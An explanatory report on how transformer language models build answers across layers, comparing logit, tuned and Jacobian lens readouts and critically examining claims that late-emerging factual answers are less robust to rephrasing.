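# When an answer appears in a transformer's layers, and whether late answers survive rephrasing

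## How a transformer turns a question into an answer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes the text through a fixed series of layers. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers, Llama-3.1-8B has 32, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 48. The answer comes out only after the last layer, but researchers can inspect the numbers that pass between layers and estimate where the answer first becomes recognisable. Some answers become recognisable well before the end, and others only in the last few layers. This has led to the suggestion that late answers reflect weaker knowledge and are more easily lost when someone rewords the question. Judging that suggestion requires knowing what happens between the layers, which a short prompt like "The capital of France is" can illustrate.

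### From words to vectors

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, so this prompt becomes five: "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is" (the leading spaces belong to the tokens). Rarer words are split into pieces. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

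Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix, and the model replaces each token in the input with its row. In the largest GPT-2, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each row is a vector of 1,600 numbers, according to nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. At this stage the vector for " is" contains no information about France. Apart from any information about position, it is the same vector the model would use for " is" in "The sky is".

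From here on, the model carries one vector per token position up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through the stream, which does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it.

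### What one layer adds

A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, and the MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer *l* updates the vector at position *i* in two steps:

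$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}\left(x_1^{\,l-1}, \dots, x_i^{\,l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^{\,l} = \tilde{x}_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}\right)$$

Here $x_i^{\,l}$ is the residual stream at position *i* after layer *l*, and $x_i^{\,0}$ is the embedding. In modern models, each sublayer first rescales its own copy of the input to a standard size, which leaves the scale of the stream itself unchanged. The equations include this rescaling in Attn and MLP.

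The attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel. At the position of " is", each head computes one weight for each of the five positions, and the weights sum to one. A position gets a large weight when a vector computed from it (the key) matches a vector computed from " is" (the query). The head then multiplies the five residual-stream vectors by its own learned matrices, takes the weighted sum of the results and adds it to the stream at " is". Information about France can reach that position only through attention. A position can draw on itself and earlier positions, but not on later ones.

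The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues set out a common reading of this as a lookup. In this reading, each column of the first matrix detects a pattern in the incoming vector, and the MLP adds the matching row of the second matrix in proportion to the strength of the match. Facts could be stored in these column-row pairs. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which the stream at the token "Jordan" already represents Michael Jordan, and the MLP's weights respond to that representation by adding facts about him.

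By analogy, an MLP might add something about Paris at the position of " France", and an attention head in a later layer might copy it to " is". This is only a plausible route. The equations allow many others, and researchers have to change part of the computation and see how the output changes to find the one a given model takes.

### From the last vector to a word

After the final layer, number *L*, the model normalises the vector at the last position, *n*, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary:

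$$z = \mathrm{Norm}\left(x_n^{\,L}\right) W_U$$

The result *z* is a list of scores called logits, one per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Suppose an invented vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 6 for " Paris", 3 for " a" and 2 for " the". Their probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding ten to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for " Paris" is 3 above the next highest, which makes " Paris" about twenty times as probable as " a". The answer's margin is this difference between its logit and the highest logit among the other tokens.

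The model runs the same calculation at every position. It is trained to predict the next token at each one, so the vector at " France" yields a prediction of what follows "The capital of France". The answer is read from the last token, " is", because its vector predicts what follows the prompt and is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. To write a longer reply, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

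Studies of factual recall therefore concentrate on the last position. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four open models questions such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" and recorded the residual stream at that position after every layer. This works best when the reply begins with the answer. A chat model may begin with a pleasantry or repeat the question, and then the last position of the prompt predicts the first word of that opening instead. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports this problem with Qwen-3.6-27B. With the model's usual chat formatting, the readout showed a generic "Here" at every layer, so the study used the bare prompt.

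### Asking for a prediction halfway up

Because every sublayer adds its output to the stream, the final vector is one long sum. Writing $a_n^{\,l}$ and $m_n^{\,l}$ for what the attention and MLP sublayers of layer *l* add at the last position,

$$x_n^{\,L} = x_n^{\,0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_n^{\,l} + m_n^{\,l}\right)$$

Stopping the sum early leaves a vector with the same number of dimensions, so the final normalisation and the unembedding can still convert it into logits. These are the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens, one of the simplest readouts that researchers apply to intermediate layers, uses this method.

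An answer can seem to arrive suddenly if we look only at the top token after each layer. Suppose that in a 32-layer model the logit of " Paris" is 3 after layer 20, 5 after layer 28 and 9 after layer 32, while the logit of " the" stays at 6. The top token is " the" after layers 20 and 28 and " Paris" after layer 32, although the logit of " Paris" had already risen by layer 28.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that an early readout will make sense. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist points out that a model could produce exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 even if each layer first rotated the vector arbitrarily. All the information would survive, but the unembedding would turn the intermediate vectors into gibberish. Ordinary training seems to discourage this because a layer that adds to its input can easily leave most of it unchanged, and because weight decay, a training penalty on large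 weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. This is a good story about why early readouts work, according to nostalgebraist, but it doesn't explain why the input token vanishes from the readout almost at once.

Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions, leaving the rest free to carry information between layers. So a layer's vector could already contain what the model needs to output "Paris" while the word itself still ranks very low. Conversely, Lincroft and colleagues note that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may have dropped out of the top predictions by the final layer.

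Models of different sizes can be compared by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Rana used a measure other than the logit lens and found that answers abruptly became readable at layer 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller model's answers therefore appear at a lower layer number but a greater relative depth, 62% compared with 47%.

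### The claim about late answers

This report examines the claim that answers which appear only in late layers are less firmly known and fail more often when the question is reworded. The claim combines findings from separate experiments. In one of them, reported in *MechLens*, Gao (2026) checked at every layer whether the correct answer's first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, using 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Across five model families, between 27% and 93% of the correct answers never reached the top ten before the final layer. These figures include questions that the model gets wrong, and Gao did not test rewordings.

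*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when two models, each with about seven billion parameters, answered paraphrased questions from ARC, a set of school science problems. Some answers also went from wrong to right, so more answers changed than the net drop suggests. Accuracy doesn't show at which layer an answer appeared, so we can't tell from this result whether the lost answers were the ones that had appeared in late layers.

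*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) compares how late the intermediate readout settles on the model's final output for wrong and right answers. Of the correlations between being wrong and settling late, 97% were positive, but 80% were below 0.3, so wrong answers tend to settle slightly later. One might guess that right answers the model is unsure of also settle later, and that these are the ones that would change if the question were reworded. Testing this requires measuring, on the same questions, the layer at which each correct answer appears and whether that answer survives rewording.

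"Deep" can describe an answer that appears in a late layer or one the model knows firmly. The claim is that late answers are not firmly known, so a reader who confuses the two meanings will take it to say the opposite. The terms "late" and "firmly known" avoid this confusion.

Four notions are easy to confuse in this discussion:

- An answer is readable at a layer if some outside method can recover it from the residual stream there.
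- An answer is computed in those layers whose work actually brings it about, so that interfering with them changes what the model says.
- Knowledge is widely usable if the model can draw on it across different wordings and tasks, which is what "deeply encoded" means when researchers apply it to knowledge.
- An output is stable if it stays the same when the wording changes and the meaning does not.

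*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models represent the expertise of the person they are talking to, describes a case where information was readable long before it had any effect.

A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, identified a person's expertise best at one particular layer. Transplanting the representation at that layer had an effect of 0.01 on the model's later state, compared with 0.86 at layer 36 and more than 0.90 from layer 40 on. The model was inferring something about a person, not recalling a stored fact, so these layer numbers may not apply to questions about capitals. For those questions too, though, being able to read information from a layer doesn't show that the model uses it.

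Wide usability and stability are harder to separate because both show up in the model's output. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) distinguishes brittle performance, where a model has learned something robustly but fails to apply it, from brittle knowledge, where the internal representation itself degrades when the wording becomes unfamiliar. Its experiments point to brittle knowledge as a likely major cause of failures, without ruling out brittle performance. If a model completes "The capital of France is" correctly but misses a reworded version, the wrong answer doesn't show which problem occurred. The model may have learned the fact robustly and failed to apply it in the new format, or it may have tied "Paris" to little more than the original phrase.

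## Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

To find the layer at which " Paris" first becomes recognisable, a researcher must choose a way to turn an intermediate vector into a ranking of tokens and a rule for how high the answer must rank to count as having appeared. Either choice can shift the result by several layers, so the same answer can count as early in one study and late in another.

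### The logit lens

The logit lens produces the ranking with parts the model already has. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, to look inside GPT-2. It treats the vector at the last position after layer *l* as if it were the final one:

$$z^{\,l} = \mathrm{Norm}\left(x_n^{\,l}\right) W_U$$

A researcher runs the prompt through the model once, saves the residual stream at the last position after every layer, applies the formula to each saved vector, and sorts the tokens by logit. The method needs no training and very little extra computation. At the last layer, it gives exactly the model's output.

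To try it out, nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the words "model with 175", the top token at some intermediate layers was "million". GPT-2's final prediction was a comma, and the actual next word is "billion". After "an aut", the readout was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". Very early layers often gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers, GPT-2's final prediction was usually near the top of the ranking, even when another token was still first.

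### When an answer counts as having appeared

Let the token with the highest logit have rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, and write $r^{\,l}(y)$ for the rank of the answer token *y* at layer *l*. The emergence layer for a threshold *k* is the first layer at which the answer is among the top *k* tokens:

$$E_k(y) = \min\{\,l : r^{\,l}(y) \le k\,\}$$

An answer that never ranks that high has no emergence layer at that *k*. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every readout, up to the last, has the same top token as the final output:

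$$D = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{top}(z^{\,m}) = \mathrm{top}(z^{\,L}) \text{ for every } m = l, \dots, L\,\}$$

Here is an invented example. A 28-layer model completes "The capital of France is" with " Paris", and a researcher applies the logit lens at every second layer. Before layer 20, " Paris" never gets above rank 400. From there its ranks are as follows:

| Layer | Relative depth | Rank of " Paris" |
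|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 400 |
| 22 | 79% | 8 |
| 24 | 86% | 30 |
| 26 | 93% | 1 |
| 28 | 100% | 1 |

The emergence layer is 22 for *k* = 10 and 26 for *k* = 1. The prediction depth is also 26, because " Paris" ranks first from that layer on. If "late" means the last fifth of the layers, " Paris" is a late answer with *k* = 1 but not with *k* = 10.

At layer 24 the rank falls to 30. This doesn't change the emergence layer, because only the first entry into the top ten counts. A researcher who required the answer to stay in the top ten would report layer 26 even with *k* = 10. The odd-numbered layers could also change the results. " Paris" might already have been in the top ten at layer 21, and if another token briefly ranked first at layer 27, the prediction depth would be 28.

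The emergence layer depends on when the correct answer appears, while the prediction depth depends on the model's final answer, even if it is wrong. Suppose the same model had ended on " Lyon", with " Lyon" first and " Paris" second at layers 26 and 28. " Paris" would still emerge at layer 22 for *k* = 10, but it would have no emergence layer for *k* = 1. The prediction depth would still be 26, but for a wrong answer. When the model is right, raising *k* can only make the emergence layer earlier or leave it unchanged, and even with *k* = 1 it can't come after the prediction depth. The shares of late answers that Gao reported therefore depend on the choice of *k* = 10, and with *k* = 1 they could only have been the same or higher.

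A fixed *k* also applies the same cutoff to a layer with one highly probable token and a layer with thousands of weak candidates. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tracked the rank of the token the model generated, but they also used a threshold that adapts to the layer. They checked whether the token was in the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 90%. This set contains only one token if that token has 95% of the probability, but it can contain much of the vocabulary if the distribution is nearly flat.

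Both the emergence layer and the prediction depth track a single token, but many answers take several. Gao followed the answer's first token, which works well if that token is distinctive, but often it isn't. In a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues, a participant gave Llama-3.1-8B a list that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, and ended with "pilot:". The word "steward" ranked highly at several intermediate layers, and the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But "co" starts many other words, so a high rank at an earlier layer wouldn't show that the model was predicting "copilot" there. Spacing also matters, because " Paris" and "Paris" are different tokens, and a researcher who follows the wrong one may conclude that the answer appeared late or never.

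*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give way to a majority, uses a broader rule for names. It takes the first token of every content word and keeps the best rank among them. It leaves out words that many names share, such as "University" and "Republic", and any token that could stand for two entities in the same test item.

Synonyms raise a similar problem. In another invented example, a question asks which country London is in, and " Britain" enters the top ten at layer 23 and " UK" at layer 27. A study that accepts only " UK" would report an emergence layer of 27, while one that accepts both would report 23. Accepting another synonym never makes the emergence layer later, so answers with many acceptable wordings will tend to appear to emerge earlier than answers with one. Accepting " United" as the start of "United Kingdom" would be riskier, because it is also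 the start of "United States". Synonyms can also increase the prediction depth. If " Britain" ranks first from layer 23 until " UK" overtakes it at layer 28, the prediction depth is 28, although the meaning of the answer settled five layers earlier.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents tokens in the form the unembedding reads. *QLENS* (2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. The readout can be biased, putting too much probability on certain tokens at an intermediate layer regardless of the prompt. The representation can also drift, so that the directions for tokens at layer 15 differ from those the unembedding reads at the end. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens fails altogether on some model families, including BLOOM and OPT.

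The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, adds a small correction before the final normalisation:

$$z^{\,l} = \mathrm{Norm}\left(x_n^{\,l} A_l + b_l\right) W_U$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$, which corrects the drift, and its own vector $b_l$, which corrects the bias. If $A_l$ is the identity matrix and $b_l$ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

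Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ and leaves the model alone. The aim is to bring the readout's probabilities, *q*, as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, *p*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. In the earlier three-token example, the final probabilities of " Paris", " a" and " the" were 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If an intermediate readout gives them 20%, 50% and 30%, the divergence is about 1.28 nats, almost entirely because the readout gives " Paris" too little probability. The lens learns from the model's own outputs on ordinary text, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

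The correction is small for one layer but adds up across layers. For the largest GPT-2, whose vectors have 1,600 numbers, $A_l$ and $b_l$ together contain about 2.6 million values. Covering all 48 layers takes about 123 million, or 8% as many as the model itself contains. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that separate lenses for about six points within each layer would have nearly half as many parameters as the model.

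For some purposes the correction hardly matters. Liu and colleagues used features from each lens to predict whether an answer would be correct. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, the logit lens gave 78.2% accuracy and the tuned lens 77.9%, against 69.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether researchers can use open models to explain the behaviour of closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on the same 100 prompts and found no significant difference, although the check used a single training run. But both comparisons pool many readouts, so their results could be similar even if individual answers appeared at quite different layers under the two lenses.

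Lenses can disagree about when an individual answer appears. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that required the model to identify Mars as an intermediate step before answering "red". With the tuned lens, "red" was the top token from 38% of the model's depth onward. With the logit lens, the readout was unintelligible until 58%, and "Mars" and "red" appeared only after that. A study of late answers could therefore classify this answer as early or fairly late, depending on which lens it used.

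Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens had predicted the final output before the model computed it. The lens is trained to match that output using any information that helps, so it can detect from an early vector that the answer will be a colour and then choose the most likely colour. A correct early readout may therefore reflect what the lens has learned about typical outputs as much as what the model has computed. The researchers found that in the first third of the layers, $A_l$ had almost no effect, and removing $b_l$ made the tuned lens's readout nearly the same as the logit lens's. Since $b_l$ is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens's better match to the final output at those layers can't come from information about the question.

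Even when the tuned lens gives a specific prediction at an early layer, the result can still be hard to interpret. When Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia-12B, an open model, on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the readouts became very confident at early layers once the model had processed "It was the best of times". They take this as a sign of memorisation. An answer that appears early because of word-for-word memorisation might well disappear if someone rewords the sentence.

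### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, which estimates what the model would become more likely to output, now or later in the text, if an intermediate vector changed slightly in a given direction. The tuned lens instead estimates which final output usually goes with a given intermediate vector.

A Jacobian is a table of such effects. If raising the fifth number in an intermediate vector by 0.01 raises the twelfth number in the final vector by 0.03, the corresponding entry is 3. For a single prompt, these entries depend on what the prompt happens to be about. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged them over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, over all positions *t* in a passage, and over the effects on that position and every later one, *t′*:

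$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\,L}}{\partial x_t^{\,l}}\right]$$

The lens uses this one average matrix in place of all the remaining layers (the transpose is there because the vectors are written as rows):

$$z^{\,l} = \mathrm{Norm}\left(x_n^{\,l} J_l^{\top}\right) W_U$$

If $J_l$ leaves the vector unchanged, this too becomes the logit lens.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, explains why averaging small effects should give different results from the tuned lens. A model processing something about basketball will often go on to compute related things, and a lens trained on final outputs picks those up as well. A very small change in the vector doesn't set off this further processing, so its effect stays closer to what the vector already contains. According to the review, noise and false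 positives are still likely because averaging over ordinary text is a crude method.

To test the lens, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that each required the model to work out a known intermediate concept, such as Mars in the question about the colour, that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked whether each lens ranked this concept highly at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two. The tuned lens did worst and found almost nothing on two sets. Swapping one concept for another also changed the model's answer more often when done along the Jacobian lens's directions than along those of the other lenses, which suggests that the Jacobian lens's directions play a part in the computation.

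The ranking reversed when Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens came first, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens came last, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They don't regard this as a defect, because the Jacobian lens isn't meant to anticipate the output. But " Paris" is the next token, so the mismatch matters when looking for the layer where it emerges. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the Jacobian lens showed words like "thoughts" and "consciousness" until the last few layers, where it switched to the next word of the count. A next token can therefore appear late in this readout because other content ranked above it.

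All three lenses gave nearly identical readouts in the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5. At earlier layers, however, the choice of lens greatly affects whether an answer is readable, so it can change whether the answer is labeled "late."

An independent test on the two smallest GPT-2 models (124 million and 355 million parameters) failed to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. On 60 prompts, the logit lens gave the model's eventual output token a better rank than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. At the remaining layer, the two lenses differed by one rank. The test used a Jacobian lens fitted on only 30 passages, but refitting it on 150 for the smaller model didn't help.

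The small sample may not be the main reason. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues needed only ten passages for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two at finding intermediate concepts. Much of the GPT-2 result also agrees with theirs, since they too found that the Jacobian lens was worst at predicting the next token. It is harder to explain why the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens on tokens one to five positions further on, which it should be good at anticipating. The gap was 8 to 9 nats on the smaller model, though the author checked only one layer. Nobody looked for intermediate concepts in GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their findings depend on model size. The test is a reason to check the Jacobian lens before relying on it in small models, but it is much weaker evidence about models the size of Sonnet 4.5.

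The GPT-2 test also showed that a token's rank can depend heavily on how common the token is. Both lenses end with the same fixed bias, which favours frequent tokens. In the earliest logit-lens readout, the token GPT-2 finally chose had a median rank of 43 with the bias and 910 without it. With a threshold of *k* = 50, over half of these tokens would have "emerged" at the very start, many only because they were common.

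### What a lens can miss

A readout at the last position can't show information that is still at another position. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" after the repeated words, but in the logit lens the token ranked poorly until the very last layers. Further readouts suggested that GPT-2 had preserved the word at its original position in the prompt. The answer appeared late because GPT-2 moved it to the last position late, regardless of how firmly the model had encoded it.

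*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that lenses also work mostly one token at a time. An idea like "prompt injection" shows up, if at all, as "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to combine them. Other information may have no obvious word for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective and asked it for the next word. It answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear in the Jacobian lens anywhere in the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, related tokens appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. In both cases the model needed to register that an adjective should follow, but the lens showed this only when the model had to name the part of speech.

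An untrained readout can be far from the final prediction, even late in the network. In *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five hybrid models with 30 to 320 billion parameters. A hybrid model replaces most of its attention layers with layers that compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. At one layer in each model, between 63% and 89% of the way through, they applied the output head directly, which amounts to the logit lens. The resulting predictions were 6.8 to 11.1 nats per token away from the final ones. For scale, a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is 10.8 nats away from a prediction that gives all its probability to one token.

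The same vectors were very informative to the model's own later layers. Each later layer normally stores a memory of every prompt token, which the model uses to write its reply. Ma and colleagues computed these memories from the vectors at the chosen layer, so that all prompt tokens except the last skipped the remaining layers. Without any training, this changed the next-token prediction by less than 0.1 nats. By that depth, the vectors for the earlier tokens already contained nearly everything the later layers needed from them, but in a form that the output head couldn't turn into a good prediction. The last token still went through every layer, so the result doesn't show that the answer was already present at the last position.

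These figures may not carry over to ordinary transformers, because two of the five models have four parallel residual streams instead of one. The figures are also averages per token, and they don't give an emergence layer for any particular answer. The divergence can also be large when the answer already ranks first. Suppose the model's final probability for " Paris" is 90%, and an intermediate readout gives it 0.1% and every other token less. The divergence is then at least 5.9 nats, although " Paris" has already emerged at that layer for *k* = 1.

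## How late factual answers become readable

In *MechLens*, Gao concludes that language models hold facts implicitly through most of their layers and that the answers "crystallize" abruptly at the end. The main evidence is the large number of answers counted as late, but the models may never have reached many of them.

### The MechLens count

Gao ran the 817 TruthfulQA questions through base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. For each question, Gao recorded the emergence layer of the correct answer's first token under the logit lens, with *k* = 10. If the token did not enter the top ten at any intermediate layer, Gao recorded the number of the last layer.

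| Model | Layers | Answers recorded at the last layer | Mean relative depth, all answers | Mean relative depth, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 96.2% | about 42% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | 97.7% | about 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | 97.5% | about 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | 95.8% | about 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | 91.9% | about 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | 82.3% | about 76% |

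The last column can be calculated from the two before it. For Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of answers count as 100% deep and the overall mean is 97.5%, so the remaining 14.1% must average about 82%.

The mean depth exceeds 80% in every model, a result Gao stresses, but mostly because of the rule for answers that were absent from the intermediate layers. Without those answers, only the two Qwen models stay above 80%. In Pythia-6.9B, which has the highest share of "late" answers, the about 54 answers that entered the top ten earlier did so, on average, before the middle of the network.

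The models might differ because of their attention mechanisms, according to Gao. Mistral's attention covers a sliding window of recent tokens, which Gao suggests lets information reach its destination earlier. Gao acknowledges that this is only a correlation. A short TruthfulQA question would also fit well inside such a window, so any effect would have to come from how the window shaped training.

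### Late or never

For Qwen2.5-7B, a recorded layer of 28 can mean that the answer entered the top ten at layer 28 or that it never entered. Gao's table labels these answers "final / never", but in the conclusion Gao treats all 702 of them as having appeared at the end. Gao doesn't report the answer's rank at the last layer, which would distinguish the two cases.

With *k* = 1, all 817 answers fall into the "final / never" group, but most of them probably never ranked first. If they had all arrived at the last layer, Qwen2.5-7B would have ranked the correct first token at the top for every question. Yet it picked the correct option in only about 22% of questions on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test. That test compares the probabilities of complete answers, so it doesn't directly measure the share of correct first tokens, but it would be surprising if a model that started every answer correctly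 did so badly.

With *k* = 100, 64.7% of the answers still don't appear in any intermediate layer. To fit Gao's account, they would have to jump from outside the top 100 at layer 27 into the top 10 at layer 28. Some may well do this, since the logit lens can work poorly until very late layers. For many others, the simpler explanation is that they also rank low at layer 28.

Gao's control experiment has the same difficulty. The models classified the sentiment of sentences from the SST-2 dataset, a task that requires no factual recall. The share in the "final / never" group fell from 84.9% on factual questions to 0.5% on sentiment for Qwen2.5-7B, from 26.8% to 2.0% for Mistral-7B, and only from 70.4% to 49.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao infers that late appearance is specific to facts, but the tasks also differ in the form of their answers, because a sentiment label is one short word and a TruthfulQA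 answer is usually a sentence.

Pythia and Gemma scored 100% on the sentiment task. Gao excluded them because their base versions can't classify sentiment without examples, so the figure doesn't mean sentiment emerges late in them. The same reasoning applies to factual questions. Under Gao's rule, a question Pythia can't answer counts as late, so the 93.4% could largely reflect how many TruthfulQA questions Pythia can't answer.

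*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of wrong factual answers, separately measures whether the correct first token is readable at intermediate layers and how it ranks at the final readout. With both measurements, a researcher can distinguish an answer that arrives late from one that never arrives, and identify an answer that was readable earlier but outranked by another token at the end.

### The tuned-lens check

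Gao repeated the Qwen2.5-7B count with a tuned lens to rule out a fault in the logit lens. The share in the "final / never" group was 85.7%, almost the same as the original 85.9%.

The two lenses didn't pick out the same answers, however. Only 74.9% of answers had the same recorded layer under both, which is lower than either share. So at most 612 answers were late under both lenses, while at least 90 were late only under the logit lens and at least 88 only under the tuned lens. More than a fifth of the answers changed category between lenses, but the totals were close because similar numbers changed in each direction. The check supports the overall percentage but not the label on any particular answer.

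Gao's averages also imply that answers appearing before the end emerged around layer 23 with the logit lens but around layer 8 with the tuned lens. Early guesses of common words may explain part of this gap. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied tuned lenses to four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in Wikipedia text, compared with about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early guesses.

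Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens's training had caused this. They retrained it with the contribution of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction. They conclude that the early vectors themselves favour common words, because the model has little information about the context yet. With the logit lens, most early predictions were rarer tokens, which they attribute to that lens's failure to decode early layers. So an answer that begins with "The" could appear very early under a tuned lens, whether or not the model can produce the fact that follows.

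### Which word stands for the answer

The choice of token matters a lot for TruthfulQA, since Gao follows only the first token of a sentence-long answer. Suppose a question asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum, and the reference answer is "It passes through your digestive system". The tracked token is "It". A model about to output "Nothing harmful" may encode the correct fact, but "It" could rank low at every layer. A model that would wrongly answer "It stays in your stomach for seven years" might rank "It" highly from an early layer.

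Gao calls the first token's emergence layer a lower bound because the rest of the answer might appear later. In a sample of 100 answers, the later tokens' mean emergence layer was within half a layer of the first tokens' mean. But if most of these later tokens were also assigned the last layer by default, the means would be close regardless of how the answers developed.

The subject categories are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Questions about logical falsehoods had a mean emergence layer of 22.1 out of 28, while every answer in history, psychology and weather was recorded at layer 28. Gao suggests that models compute answers about logical falsehoods but have to retrieve the others from memory. But a category in which every answer is recorded at layer 28 could consist entirely of answers that never appeared. The categories may also differ in how their reference answers begin.

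Gupta and colleagues found that factual answers appeared much earlier in Pythia-6.9B, one of the models Gao studied. They used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and kept only the cases the model got right, which removes the "never" group. On average, single-token answers appeared around layer 15 of 32, and the first token of longer answers around layer 25. In Llama 3 8B, the corresponding layers were 20 and 25. The datasets and lenses differ, so the contrast with Gao's 93.4% has no single cause. Still, the results suggest that factual answers in Pythia can become readable well before the last layer when the prompt calls for a short answer and the model knows it.

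The length of an answer can affect its emergence layer too. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. In an answer like "New York City", "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text, so its early appearance doesn't mean the model has learned it more firmly than "New".

For wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues used another model to check whether the output was a factual claim and where it ended. Among these wrong answers, multi-token ones appeared no later on average than single-token ones. The extra delay for multi-token answers was present only when the model was right, so it would be odd to treat it as a sign of weak knowledge.

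The kind of text the model is about to produce may matter even more than the length of the answer. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, Gao found that the "final / never" share fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. A base model may continue a question with another question or a general remark, and then even an answer it knows needn't rank highly. The instruction-trained model is more likely to answer directly. Gao didn't test this explanation, but it seems unlikely that instruction training moved the facts behind nearly half the questions to other layers. The answers that appeared before the last layer in the pilot were still late, at about 86% of the model's depth on average.

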